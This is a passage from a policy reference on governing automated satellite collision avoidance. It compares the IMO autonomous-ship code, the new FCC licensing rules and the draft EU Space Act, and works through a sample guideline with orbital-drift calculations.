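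The guidelines allow the operator to cancel but do not require it, so an engineer who compares both conjunctions can let the burn proceed or choose a better one. An automatic rule has to include that comparison and a default for when ground controllers cannot respond in time. Under the Japanese text, an announced burn goes ahead in that case, which is usually right for an avoidance burn but may be wrong for a routine one.

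Ordinary operators could adopt one idea from servicing rules almost unchanged, which is to plan for loss of control before it happens. Japan's rule for non-collision paths calls for an estimate of the probability of collision if the satellite stopped working during the approach. An operator could make the same estimate for a constellation satellite after every burn, covering the time people would need to take over. The 48-hour check in AIAA's guide partly does this, but it lets an operator accept a new conjunction and plan a second burn, which the satellite may never make if someone has just halted its automation.

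The check would sometimes fail in crowded orbits, where a satellite may have no path that stays clear of everything for two days. In that case the halt should block new routine burns at once but leave avoidance running until engineers have taken over the next conjunctions. That only works if the avoidance software is working correctly. DART's avoidance software shared its bad data with the guidance system, so a halt that left avoidance running would have kept the spacecraft acting on that data. An operator would therefore need to check the software's position data against a separate source, such as ground tracking, before leaving avoidance on.

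## The voluntary code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships, and it has set dates for a binding version. The code covers what a ship does when its software reaches its limits, how a person takes over and what records the operator keeps. A guideline for autonomous manoeuvres in orbit would have to answer similar questions.

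### From a voluntary code to a binding one

Most ship safety rules assume a crew. IMO found in a review, summarised in its *Autonomous shipping*, that several treaties rely on manual controls, bridge alarms, and people to keep watch and fight fires. The review began in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) supplements the existing rules. It applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, when the state where a ship is registered finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. Like most satellite licences, it excludes military craft. IMO (2026) announced the adoption on 21 May, and the code took effect on 1 July. It uses "should" throughout, but one of its stated principles is that the drafting should make a later switch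 to mandatory status easier.

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the next steps:

- In December 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee is to work on the framework for an "experience-building phase", a trial period for the voluntary code.
- In 2028, it is to develop the binding code, using the results of the trial.
- By 1 July 2030, it expects to adopt the binding code.
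- On 1 January 2032, the binding code is due to enter into force.

*Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported a plan to adopt the voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and to have the binding one in force on 1 January 2028. Those dates have slipped, and the binding code is now four years behind. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), several delegations called the new timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept 2030 as its target for adoption but acknowledged that it might have to revisit the date.

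The trial also has no design yet, because the working group ran out of time in May. In December a new group is to draft a reporting template and specifications for a shared data store. Until governments report in a common format, nobody can say how well shipowners comply. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea a three-stage plan modelled on the trial for IMO's ballast water treaty. Some delegations warned that reporting must not become too burdensome, and that the 2030 date should not matter more than the quality of the rules.

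Even so, the plan includes a template for comparable reports and a date by which they feed into a binding text, both of which the UN guidelines for space lack. COPUOS only invites states to describe their experience with its sustainability guidelines.

### What happens when the software reaches its limits

Under the code, every autonomous ship should have an "operational envelope", a description of the conditions in which it can operate safely. The envelope covers the waters the ship may use, the traffic, the weather, the quality of its communications, and the division of tasks between people and software. It is a broad limit on authority because the ship should not continue normal operation outside it.

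If one system fails but the ship as a whole can stay within its envelope, it may carry on in what the code calls a "degraded state". If it cannot stay within the envelope, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have defined in advance. The owner has to assess the risk of each fallback state, and the procedures for entering and leaving it must be testable. Depending on the risk, the ship may need several independent fallback states available at any time. It should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, and raise an alert if it needs to enter one and cannot.

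The code does not prescribe a fallback state. Anchoring is one possibility, because anchors should work automatically or by remote command during a fallback. Whatever the owner chooses, the response should avoid harming other ships while the vessel returns to normal operation, a condition that a satellite's safe mode does not include.

A ship can enter a fallback state without a human order, for example when it loses its connection to the shore. The Maritime Executive's *The MASS Code*, an opinion article, argues that a safe fallback cannot depend on perfect communications or on people immediately understanding the situation. The argument is at least as strong for satellites, which may be out of contact when something goes wrong. An emergency stop that only the ground can trigger would not help then, so a satellite also needs conditions under which its software halts itself.

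Under the code, if attackers take over the control centre, a separate mechanism should cut it off and the ship should enter a fallback state until a secure centre or someone on board can take control. Operators of automated satellites face the same problem, because an intruder who can send an emergency stop could disable collision avoidance across a whole fleet.

### The master's power to intervene

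A human master should be responsible for the ship at all times, whether it is under remote or autonomous control. The master can work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board, but must otherwise be on the ship. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time. It should never be possible to control the ship from two places at once, and both the ship and the centre should show where the ship is being controlled from.

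The override for the navigation software should be simple to operate, take effect immediately and be independent of that software so that a fault in it cannot also block the command to stop. NASA's investigators recommended a similar separation for the sensors after the DART collision.

A person who can override the system immediately may still make a bad decision. The code also recommends "ample time and sufficient information" for the person taking over, and a remote operator may have neither if another ship turns unexpectedly. Satellite operators often have more time, because they usually learn of a conjunction hours or days ahead. They lose this advantage if the other satellite manoeuvres late, as in the 2025 encounter that SpaceX described.

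The code limits the software's authority over the route more tightly than its authority to avoid a collision. The software should not be able to use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. It should keep the ship within preset distances of the planned route and alert the master if conditions require it to depart from the plan. When avoiding a collision, the software should follow the international collision regulations, act in good time and not create another intolerable risk. The provisions on collision avoidance do not require the master to approve individual turns.

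The same division would suit satellites. An operator could require human approval for changes to a satellite's working orbit and allow the software to make avoidance burns by itself within set limits.

Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, points out that the code moves the master's role from the bridge to a remote centre without settling who is legally responsible when something goes wrong. Naming a responsible person still helps other operators, who then know that somebody has authority over the software. The contact points in the UN guidelines for space do not have that authority.

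### Records and reports

The ship's systems should log enough detail to fully reconstruct its operations, including automated decisions. The owner should keep the data for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state or accident investigators on request. The ship also needs a voyage data recorder, similar to an aircraft's black box, and its remote centre should keep its own data in tamper-proof storage.

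This would meet much of the need for evidence after an accident, but it is not a post-manoeuvre report. The record-keeping provisions do not require the owner to send anything unless an authority asks, and other ships receive nothing. That matters less at sea than in orbit, because other crews can usually see a ship turn.

The 30-day minimum would also be too short for satellites. SpaceX filed its latest half-yearly report on 1 July, covering manoeuvres up to the end of May. An operator that kept its logs for only 30 days could have deleted all the logs for that period by then, and the regulator would have had nothing to check the totals against.

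### The machinery behind the code

The 30-day period is the only number in the code's provisions on fallback, intervention and logging. Terms such as "intolerable risk" leave much to judgement, whereas the disposal rule is little more than a number. Vague terms do less harm in this code because officials assess each ship individually.

Under the code, the state where a ship is registered, called its flag state, reviews the design. Testing and final approval follow before normal operation. The owner has to show that the ship is as safe as a conventional one. If the flag state is satisfied, the ship receives a safety certificate. The remote centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Surveyors return every year, and should also return after software replacements that may affect the system's stability or security. Certificates lapse if the owner misses a survey or moves the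 ship to another flag state.

Flag states can delegate surveys and certificates to classification societies, organisations that write technical rules for ships and check that ships meet them. DNV is one of these societies, and its *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* lists operating limits, fallback arrangements and test evidence among the things central to an approval. According to IMO, the societies' international association proposed changes to the draft code together with Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, and gave technical advice on the certificates. The engineers who will have to apply the code could therefore point out gaps before its adoption. The weakness of the system is that owners pay the societies that inspect their ships and can look for a lenient flag.

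Under SOLAS, port officials can examine a foreign ship's certificates and detain the ship if its condition does not match them. They cannot detain a ship merely because it lacks a certificate under a voluntary code. But the code is already linked to binding law, because an autonomous ship may be unable to meet SOLAS rules written for ships with a crew. If the flag state accepts compliance with the code instead, it should record the exemption or equivalent arrangement on the ship's SOLAS certificates, which port officials can inspect.

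IMO plans to make the code binding by adding a chapter to SOLAS, a method it has used before. *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 105th Session* includes a draft SOLAS chapter to make a code for ships carrying industrial personnel mandatory. Technical amendments to SOLAS generally take effect on a set date unless enough member states object, so IMO does not have to wait for each government to ratify them. A separate treaty on autonomous ships would bind only the states that joined it.

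### How far the model fits satellites

In 2024, the International Institute of Space Law's working group recommended borrowing from maritime law in proposals for COPUOS that also included a code of conduct. It drew on IMO's port and ship security code for encryption, access controls and security plans for AI systems in space, and on the SOLAS chapter on navigation for common communication protocols, compatible data formats and real-time tracking of spacecraft. It also saw IMO's coordination of search and rescue as a model for handling emergencies in orbit, and looked to an IMO convention on hazardous cargoes for ideas on liability and insurance. These ideas could make it easier to exchange information and settle claims, but they do not give anyone the power to stop a satellite or limit what its software may do. IMO's new code is more useful on those points, but IMO adopted it 17 months after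 the working group finished its report.

Some of the new code cannot apply in orbit. A ship can slow down, anchor or go to port, while a satellite that stops manoeuvring keeps moving at orbital speed. Surveyors can board a ship every year, but nobody can inspect most satellites after launch, and there is no port where a regulator could detain one. Regulators have to rely on tests before launch, data from the satellite and tracking from the ground.

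The other difference is that IMO's committee can adopt a code, amend SOLAS and, if necessary, vote, whereas COPUOS decides by consensus and cannot amend the space treaties. At its May session, the IMO committee adopted a resolution on shipping around the Strait of Hormuz by roll-call vote. The ITU has binding regulations, but they cover radio frequencies and the orbits associated with them, not collision avoidance. The working group expects voluntary space rules to become customary law if states keep following them out of a sense of commitment. That can happen, but nobody can predict when, or be sure which parts of a guideline have become binding.

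Shipowners also have a stronger reason than satellite operators to follow a voluntary code. SOLAS assumes that ships have a crew, so an owner who wants to sail without one needs the flag state's permission, and complying with the code is a way to get it. Space treaties make no such assumption, so a satellite operator can automate its manoeuvres without a treaty exemption and gains no new permission by following a guideline. A national regulator could create a similar incentive by requiring specific approval for autonomous manoeuvres.

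The certification of remote centres would be the easiest part of the code to transfer to satellites, because their control centres are on the ground too. Inspectors could visit one, order a test of the stop command and check who is on duty at night. A separate certificate for each of SpaceX's more than 9,000 satellites would be impractical, but a regulator could certify the centre for a satellite design and a maximum fleet size. IMO's code already links approval to workload. If a centre approved to control one ship takes on a second, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind its approval. For a constellation, the regulator could repeat the review whenever the fleet outgrew the number of satellites that the staff had shown they could take over after a halt.

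## A sample guideline and a worked manoeuvre

The nine clauses below are an illustration written for this reference, and no organisation has adopted them. They are meant for satellites in low Earth orbit that avoid collisions automatically. Each clause is followed by the existing text it draws on, if there is any. The figures suit the worked example that follows, and an operator with weaker thrusters or fewer ground stations would need different ones.

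### Emergency stop

1. Staff on duty should be able to halt automatic burns with a single command, for one satellite or for the whole fleet. The command should take effect within two hours, and the operator should test it every three months.

The latest edition of NASA's collision avoidance handbook (2026) recommends that operators be able to pause or abort any burn planned by an automated system, whether on the ground or on board. It also recommends that they be able to suspend automatic avoidance while another operator moves, as SpaceX did for OneWeb. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), the European standard that grades onboard autonomy, requires that ground staff be able to switch each autonomous function on and off. Neither document sets a time limit or a test interval, so the sample guideline's figures for both are new. Two hours is a little more than one orbit, which is enough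 if the satellite passes a ground station on every orbit.

2. After a stop, the satellite should make no new burns on its own. A burn that the operator has already announced should go ahead unless staff cancel it after comparing the risks on both paths. Within an hour, the operator should tell others that the satellite no longer avoids them and name the person handling its conjunctions.

The rule on announced burns comes from Japan's collision-avoidance guidelines, which do not require the comparison. NASA and AIAA recommend keeping a satellite's status up to date but set no deadline. The satellite guidelines have no equivalent of the named person, although IMO's ship code requires a responsible master.

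3. The software should halt itself if its estimate of the satellite's position differs from an independent source by more than 500 metres. It should then also hold announced burns until a person has checked them, and only a person should restart it.

ECSS requires failure detection to be independent of normal control, for example by using different sensors. It also requires a function that ground staff have switched off in normal operation to stay off until they switch it on again. The 2025 edition puts recovery from safe mode under ground control as well, and clause 3 of the sample guideline extends this rule to a halt that the software triggers itself. No existing text sets a distance for such a halt.

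### Authority limits

4. For each conjunction, the software may use up to 2 centimetres a second of speed change without approval to avoid a collision, and burns of the same size to return to its planned orbit afterwards. If nobody answers a request for approval before the last useful moment, and the probability of collision (Pc) is still above 1 in 10,000, it may use up to 10 centimetres a second.

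No existing text for satellites caps the size of an avoidance burn. The larger allowance is for warnings that arrive late.

5. Before a burn, a service that holds other operators' paths should screen the new one. The Pc should fall to 3 in a million or less, and no new conjunction should exceed 1 in 10,000. A burn that misses either figure needs approval, except in the emergency that clause 4 describes.

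Both figures come from NASA. Clause 5 is stricter than AIAA's guide, which lets an operator rely on a second burn.

6. If the other craft has people on board, the software should not burn unless the two operators have agreed to it, even in an emergency.

This follows the rules of the road of the Space Safety Coalition.

### Reports

7. The operator should publish a new ephemeris and the time, direction and size of the burn at least four hours beforehand. If less time remains, it should do so as soon as the software decides.

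NASA lists the same details and wants anyone to be able to download them. Its handbook sets no fixed notice period, and the sample guideline's four-hour period is new.

8. Within an hour of the burn, or half an hour after an emergency burn, the operator should confirm what the satellite did and correct the ephemeris if necessary.

NASA recommends "rapidly" submitting a new ephemeris if a burn fails or differs from the plan. The example below supplies the number.

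9. The operator should tell the regulator and the other operator in the conjunction whether software made the decision, what risk triggered it and which limit applied. It should keep the software's inputs for a year.

No satellite guideline requires an operator to explain an autonomous burn to outsiders. ECSS requires satellites to report anomalies to their own ground staff, with the time and a record of the input data, so many operators will already have much of the material for such an explanation.

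### One burn, step by step

Two satellites with a combined radius of 10 metres are due to pass 300 metres apart, one above the other, on paths that cross at right angles. With a position error of 200 metres, the collision probability is about 4 in 10,000, four times the usual threshold. The warning arrives 18 hours before closest approach. One satellite is automated and engineers steer the other by hand, so by default the automated one moves.

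The software plans a burn of 2 centimetres a second, against the direction of travel, 12 hours before closest approach. The average drift along the orbit is:

shift ≈ 3 × speed change × time

A velocity change of 0.02 metres a second shifts the satellite by about 2.6 kilometres over 43,200 seconds (12 hours). The formula leaves out the short-period terms, which describe a back-and-forth swing that repeats every orbit. For this burn the swing is at most about 75 metres, which hardly matters after 12 hours but is significant if the burn comes in the last orbit or two before an encounter.

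When the paths cross at right angles, about 70 per cent of the shift widens the miss, and the rest changes only the time at which the satellites pass. They now miss each other by about 1.9 kilometres. A burn of 0.7 centimetres a second would be enough to meet the target collision probability of 3 in a million, which requires a miss of about 690 metres. The larger burn allows for bad data, because it would still meet the target if the true position error were 700 metres instead of 200.

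| Time of the burn before closest approach | Shift along the orbit | Pc after the burn |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2.6 km | Effectively zero |
| 6 hours | 1.3 km | 1 in 90 million |
| 4 hours | 860 m | 1 in 260,000 |
| 2 hours | 430 m | 1 in 7,900 |

The target is about 1 in 310,000, so a burn of 2 centimetres a second is no longer enough once fewer than about four hours remain. If the operator had to wait 16 hours for the Space Force's screening, the software would have two hours left, and its full allowance would not bring the risk even below the usual threshold. Since May 2025, the Office of Space Commerce has offered test users of the US government's traffic system screening results within two to five minutes. With a service like that, the software can have its plan screened and published almost six hours before the burn.

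Acting this early means making some burns that new tracking would have shown to be unnecessary. Once the software has announced a plan, NASA advises flying it even if a more efficient one turns up. After the encounter the satellite would keep drifting by about 5 kilometres a day, so the software has to plan and announce the return as well.

### The reporting deadline

Suppose the thrusters fail to fire. The published ephemeris includes the burn, so the satellite departs from its published path as fast as if it had made an unannounced burn, by about 216 metres an hour. It is 500 metres off, the limit of the Space Safety Coalition's accuracy goal, after:

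500 ÷ (3 × 0.02) ≈ 8,300 seconds, or about 2.3 hours

A notice after that comes too late, because other operators have been screening against a path that is wrong by more than the goal allows. If operators took the full three hours that the ISO 9490 draft gives them for a new ephemeris, the error would grow to about 650 metres.

Clause 8 allows one hour rather than 2.3 because no ephemeris is perfect and other operators need time to react. If the prediction was already 300 metres off in the same direction, the error would reach 500 metres in less than an hour. After an emergency burn of 10 centimetres a second, the satellite is 500 metres from its old path in about 36 minutes, short-period terms included, so the clause allows only half an hour in that case.

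An operator can meet either deadline only if it receives data from the satellite in time. The software should therefore schedule burns so that the satellite passes a ground station or has a relay link soon afterwards.

Here is the report for the example, with invented names and dates. The thrusters delivered slightly less than planned.

| Item | Entry | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Example-17, automated avoidance | All operators |
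| Conjunction | With Example-B, 15 March, 06:00 UTC | All operators |
| Burn | 14 March, 18:00 UTC, against the direction of travel; 2.0 cm/s planned, 1.9 cm/s achieved | All operators |
| New ephemeris | Published 18:40 UTC, includes the achieved burn | All operators |
| Next burn | Return to planned orbit after the encounter; separate notice to follow | All operators |
| Status and contact | Automation running; duty engineer reachable at any hour | All operators |
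| Decision | By software, without human approval, within the 2 cm/s limit | Regulator, operator of Example-B |
| Trigger | Pc of 4 in 10,000 at 12:00 UTC on 14 March; miss 300 m, position error 200 m, combined radius 10 m | Regulator, operator of Example-B |
| Result | Predicted miss 1.8 km; Pc below 1 in a billion; no new conjunction above 1 in 10,000 within 48 hours | Regulator, operator of Example-B |

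The deadline for this report was 19:00 UTC. By about 20:20 the satellite would have been 500 metres from its old path.

### Three changes to the case

If the operator of Example-B doesn't answer, Example-17 burns anyway, since the default makes it responsible. Example-B might make the same burn at the same time, which would still leave the two satellites 300 metres apart. NASA recommends telling the other operator that the satellite already has the data it needs and will act on them. A shared screening service like the one NASA tested with its Starling satellites can record that promise even if the other operator doesn't answer.

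The software should also keep screening after its burn. If the conjunction reappears six hours before closest approach, the software will have already used its 2 centimetres a second, and a person has to approve the second burn. A first burn of 0.7 centimetres a second would have left nearly enough for the second, but given less protection against bad data.

In the second variation, a navigation fault triggers the stop six hours before closest approach. If Example-17 made its burn 12 hours before closest approach, the stop does no harm in this conjunction, because the satellite keeps drifting away from the danger with its thrusters off, much as a passively safe servicer does. But the fault may have begun before the burn, so staff have to confirm the new path with ground tracking. They also have to bring the satellite back, because the software can no longer do it.

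A stop is worse if the warning came late and the burn is still in the queue, because it holds the burn and the Pc stays at 4 in 10,000 until a person acts. For about two hours, staff could still meet the target with a burn of 2 centimetres a second. Half an orbit before closest approach, they would need about 7 centimetres a second. ECSS requires that a satellite can go straight from safe mode into a mode for changing its orbit on command from the ground, which would save time here.

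If the other craft is crewed, clause 6 blocks the burn, however small. A Pc of 4 in 10,000 is 40 times the threshold that operators of crewed spacecraft use, so the craft's operator is probably already planning to move it, and an unexpected burn could undo that plan. Eighteen hours is normally enough for the two control teams to talk. Under an agreement like the one between NASA and SpaceX, the uncrewed satellite has to move, so failing to burn would be a mistake. The software therefore needs a list of the agreements that apply to each crewed craft. If nobody answers, a person should check whether the crewed craft's operator has published a new path before following the Space Safety Coalition's advice to manoeuvre.

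### Objections

SpaceX argues that tight limits can block an escape, citing the encounter in late 2025 in which another satellite changed course five hours beforehand. SpaceX has not published the position error, but with a predicted miss of 60 metres, an hour for planning and the other figures from the example, a burn four hours before the encounter would have to be about 2.3 centimetres a second, just over the limit in clause 4. Waiting another hour for approval would raise that to about 3. The delay uses some extra fuel, but if no answer comes, the software can still act within its larger allowance.

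Pavanello and colleagues expect that keeping a person in every decision will soon become unsustainable. Approving every Starlink avoidance burn, at the latest rate of about 1,100 a day, would mean one approval every 76 seconds.

The cap works worst when two satellites meet nearly head-on. A shift along the orbit then hardly increases the miss distance, so the satellite has to change its height, and a burn of 2 centimetres a second changes it by 75 metres at most. In the example, the emergency allowance would reduce the risk of a head-on encounter to about 1 in 200,000, well below the threshold but still above the target. An operator whose satellites often meet others this way would need a higher cap. But a high cap is also risky, because a navigation fault can make a harmless conjunction look like an emergency. The software should therefore pass the position check in clause 3 before it uses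 the larger allowance.

Another objection is that reports may reveal military or commercial secrets, but a satellite's path is becoming hard to hide. SpaceX publishes its satellites' ephemerides every hour, and its Stargaze system identifies unannounced manoeuvres by other spacecraft, according to SmallSat News (2026). Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils 'Stargaze' space tracking system* (2026) reports that the satellite that changed course in 2025 was Chinese. Its burn became known even though its operator did not announce it. These accounts rest largely on SpaceX's description of its system.

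The reasons for a burn are more sensitive because they show an operator's thresholds and the quality of its data, so the last three rows of the sample report go only to the regulator and the other operator. This fits the Space Safety Coalition's condition that exchanges respect proprietary information and export rules, and AIAA's advice that a satellite's mission capabilities remain private. Rivals could still estimate how much propellant a satellite has used by adding up its published burns. The objection to publishing is stronger for military satellites, since the timing of a burn can show what the satellite is about to observe, and no report format solves that. Their operators could at least publish a status notice when a satellite cannot avoid others.

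Finally, there may be too many reports for people to read. Starlink alone would produce more than 200,000 in half a year. Most are for operators' computers, which can discard any that do not affect their own satellites, just as AIAA advises operators to filter collision warnings. People need to see only emergency burns, stops and failures. SpaceX's latest half-yearly report lists 22 failures, less than one a week. An ECSS rule bars a satellite from repeating an alarm each time its software detects the same failure. Operators could likewise reduce the number of reports by sending one per conjunction and updating it.

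## How licensing regimes could take up the guidance

No operator has to follow the sample guideline unless a state puts it into a licence. Two large sets of licensing rules are changing. The FCC replaced its satellite rules in July 2026, and the European Union is negotiating a Space Act that would also cover foreign operators who sell services in the EU. France, which authorises satellites under its own space law, revised its technical regulation in 2024 and may have to change it again to match the EU's rules.

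### What the FCC adopted

The FCC proposed its new rules in October 2025, and about 86 parties commented. The vote on 22 July 2026 was unanimous, according to SpaceQ's *FCC overhauls orbital licensing with new Part 100 framework* (2026). The main aim of the order, the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), is to grant licences faster. The Commission will presume that an application is in the public interest if it complies with the rules, an approach it calls "default to yes". Applicants mostly certify that they meet a requirement, without explaining how. Licences last 20 years by default.

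The package mostly loosens the rules, but it adds several duties that affect autonomous manoeuvres. Every operator must name at least one person responsible for collision avoidance who is available at all hours and "authorized and capable of making operational decisions". This requirement goes further than the UN guidelines or the ISO 9490 draft. Operational decisions would presumably include halting the software, though the FCC does not specify this.

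The contact list is less reliable. The FCC proposed that operators correct outdated contact details within 48 hours, but gave them ten days after some objected that a change could fall on a weekend. SpaceX wanted applicants to certify that they would post their contacts on Space-Track.org, but the FCC only encouraged operators to share them.

Operators must also send "accurate and timely" ephemerides, including planned manoeuvres and margins of error, to the Space Force and to at least one US tracking service that the FCC recognises. The rule does not define "timely". For now the FCC encourages an update every eight hours in low orbit and a first ephemeris within eight hours of a satellite's release, which would narrow the gap behind the 2025 dispute between SpaceX and CAS Space. Even with updates every eight hours, if a burn of 2 centimetres a second failed just after one update, the published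 path could be wrong by about 1.7 kilometres before the next.

Operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit must file a safety report every January and July, as SpaceX already does. It covers the number of conjunctions, how many led to a manoeuvre or to coordination, and how many satellites the operator retired, held back from deployment or saw re-enter. SpaceX had asked for wider disclosure, which this requirement partly provides. In the general report, operators do not have to include outages of the avoidance system, and they count satellites that can no longer manoeuvre among the retired ones without having to give causes. NASA wanted more information on high-risk events and the quality of ephemerides, in a standard format. The FCC declined for now because of the burden on operators, but asked for further comment.

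Capella, a satellite operator, argued that such reports repeat what the ephemerides already show. The FCC replied that an ephemeris may not show which manoeuvres were responses to conjunctions. That is also a good argument for clause 9 of the sample guideline, under which an operator explains each autonomous burn, but the FCC used it only to justify half-yearly totals.

Finally, an operator that receives a conjunction warning must "take all possible steps to assess and mitigate the collision risk". Until now applicants only had to certify that they would. An operator that halted its automation and left warnings unanswered would be in breach, so it would need staff ready to take over after an emergency stop. The wording also fits poorly with an authority limit that holds back a burn while the software waits for approval. An operator could reply that the limit prevents worse errors, but a regulator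 that wanted such limits would do well to allow for them in the rule.

None of these duties is specific to manoeuvres that software decides on. However, the new rulebook already regulates stop commands and automatic shutdown for radio transmitters in detail. Small messaging satellites that share frequencies with military weather satellites must switch off their transmitters if they have received no reset signal from their operator for 72 hours, and must be able to shut down instantly on command. The operator must initially be able to change frequency within 125 minutes of a notice from the Defense Department, and later demonstrate once a year that it can. If it fails a demonstration, the FCC must impose further conditions, which can include ending the interfering operations immediately.

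Clause 1 of the sample guideline, with its two-hour limit and regular tests, is very similar, so the FCC would not need a new way to regulate a stop command. It could not copy the 72-hour switch-off, though, because a satellite that stops avoiding others may endanger them, whereas a transmitter that goes silent does not endanger anyone.

The FCC can fine operators or revoke their licences, and some failures, such as missing the final deadline for launching a first satellite, end a licence automatically. Applicants with a record of violations lose the presumption in their favour. The Commission refused to sort violations into tiers but keeps discretion over enforcement. It also rejected periodic reviews of whether operators do what they certified. Revocation is an awkward penalty for satellite operators, because an operator that loses its licence still has to control its satellites until they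 come down.

The FCC's Space Bureau is to announce when the rules take effect. They will then apply to existing licensees as well, but the conditions in those licences will remain in force, so SpaceX will keep its fuller reporting duty.

### The EU Space Act and the French regulation

The European Commission proposed the Space Act on 26 June 2025. The member states negotiate their version in the Council of the European Union, where they worked from a compromise text of 30 March 2026. All member states still had reservations while they examined the text, according to the Council's *Progress report on the EU Space Act* (8 May 2026). The European Parliament had not adopted its position when the International Bar Association's *EU Space Act* reviewed the negotiations. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's space commissioner, hoped for agreement in the second half of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Member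 States note progress on Space Act*.

The draft Act has rules on collision avoidance, trackability and orbital traffic. European operators would need a certificate of compliance and foreign ones a registration, and both would lead to an entry in an EU register. The pressure to comply would come largely from the value of EU customers. The legislative tracker BILL gives a start date 24 months after the Act enters into force and an exemption for anything launched before 2030, which would cover every satellite now in orbit. BILL's summary still includes a voluntary EU label that the Council has deleted, so the dates may have changed too.

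Voluntary texts would enter EU law mainly through Article 112a of the Act, on standards. In the Council's version, technical specifications that fill in the Act's details should build on the UN guidelines, ISO standards and ECSS methods. ECSS's requirement that ground staff can switch off each autonomous function, for example, could therefore become EU law without ministers debating it. The Council's list omits the Space Safety Coalition and AIAA, but the Coalition's classes of spacecraft could still enter through ISO standards.

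The Council would exclude firms that provide collision-avoidance services from the Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The Act could then require an operator to send a corrected path promptly, but could not require a private screening service to process it.

The Council's draft would limit how far France's technical regulation could go beyond the Act. Only the state that certifies an operator could apply stricter requirements, and only where they are objectively necessary. If it could justify the need, France could add a one-hour reporting deadline for operators it certifies, but not for a satellite that Germany had certified.

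Member states have also asked how the Act would affect their liability under the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention. An EU certificate would not change which states count as launching states. If a state's satellite caused a collision, the state might offer the certificate as evidence that it was not at fault, but the other side would answer that the certificate proved little about the specific manoeuvre involved.

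### One deadline, five routes

Clause 8 of the sample guideline gives an operator an hour to confirm an ordinary autonomous burn. Its practical effect depends on how a regulator adopts it.

The mildest method is to ask applicants how soon they will confirm a burn. An operator could answer "three hours" and still get its licence. In the United States the answer could bind the operator, because the new rules require operators to follow the debris plans they submit. This encourages cautious answers. The form could instead ask applicants to certify that they report within an hour. Some certifications in the new rules are optional, in that an applicant who cannot make one needs no waiver but must supply more information. If this certification worked the same way, an operator that met the deadline would have less to explain.

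Several operators have resisted even disclosure requirements, asking the FCC to reconsider those it introduced in 2020 on manoeuvrability and other matters (FCC, 2024). The Commission declined to change the rules in January 2024.

A condition in a single licence is stronger but narrower. Only that operator would have to arrange ground contact soon after every burn. It might accept the condition to win approval for a larger constellation, as SpaceX did with its half-yearly reports. The regulator could also adjust the deadline, for example by allowing two hours for a company whose satellites make only very small burns. But the condition might stay in the licence for 20 years.

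The third method is to cite a standard in a rule, as the FCC does with radio limits that the ITU sets. If the FCC cited ISO 9490 and the final version kept the draft's deadlines, every operator under the rule would have three hours to publish a new ephemeris, which was too long in the worked example. If the FCC cited the whole standard, operators would also have to give notice before each burn. US rules incorporate a particular edition of an outside text, so a stricter later edition would not bind operators until the FCC updated the citation.

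In a technical regulation like France's, officials write the one-hour limit into the law. They can base it on safety rather than on what ISO's members could agree, but they also have to keep it up to date. Before launch, the operator would have to show that it could comply, for instance by submitting a schedule of ground-station passes. An exception like the one in France's 2011 disposal rules could cover satellites that pass a ground station too rarely to comply.

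The last method is a harmonised standard, which the EU uses for product safety. The law states a general duty, and a European standard supplies the detail. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply, while others may prove compliance in their own way. The Council says it aligned Article 112a with existing legislation, so the Space Act may work similarly.

Suppose the Act required operators to correct a wrong path promptly and a standard set the limit at one hour. An operator that met the limit would need no further proof, but one that took two hours would have to show that others still had adequate data. It might succeed in the worked example, because the satellite would be about 430 metres off, within the 500-metre goal. It would fail if the original prediction was already poor.

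Any binding deadline also has to allow for the number of manoeuvres. SpaceX made about 207,000 avoidance manoeuvres in its latest half-year, so even if it confirmed 99.9 per cent of them on time, about 207 reports would be late. With no tiers of violation, the operator would depend on the FCC's discretion to treat a report five minutes late differently from one never sent. A better rule might require 99.9 per cent of confirmations within an hour and all of them within two.

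### Rules that age and rules that conflict

The argument that early rules lock in old technology is strongest for numbers that depend on current equipment. For ephemerides, the FCC encouraged an eight-hour interval first and let the Space Bureau set requirements later, as experience grows. This avoids setting a number too early but leaves nothing to enforce in the meantime. The FCC also told the Bureau to update the safety reports periodically so that they are "no more burdensome than necessary", which points only towards shorter reports.

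A deadline for confirming burns is less likely to go out of date than a rule requiring a particular kind of software or a person's approval for every burn, because a deadline does not prescribe a method. The FCC is also asking for comment on "operational envelopes", within which a licensee could change its operations without new permission. The Commission is thinking largely of technical parameters in licences, but an envelope could also include the largest burn that software may make without approval. The operator could then replace the software as often as it liked, provided each new version kept to the limit.

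Different national rules are a smaller problem for reports than for emergency stops. An operator that faces a one-hour deadline in one country and a three-hour deadline in another can meet both by reporting within an hour. The extra work comes from different forms and recipients, since the FCC requires ephemerides to go to a US tracking service and other states may want them sent to their own. Rules for stops, however, can contradict each other. Japan's guidelines let an announced burn go ahead unless the ground intervenes. If another state required every stop to cancel all queued burns, a satellite serving both markets could not follow both rules.

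The EU wants the Space Act to replace a patchwork of national rules, but some member states fear that it will add a second layer that duplicates their own procedures. Much also depends on whether the EU and the United States accept each other's licences. The Council has drafted a separate path for operators from countries with equivalent rules, but the trade newsletter *Journal of Space Commerce* points out that US-authorised companies would not qualify automatically. The US government sent the European Commission its comments on the draft last November, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (April 2026)*.

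### Lenient states and the companies that write the rules

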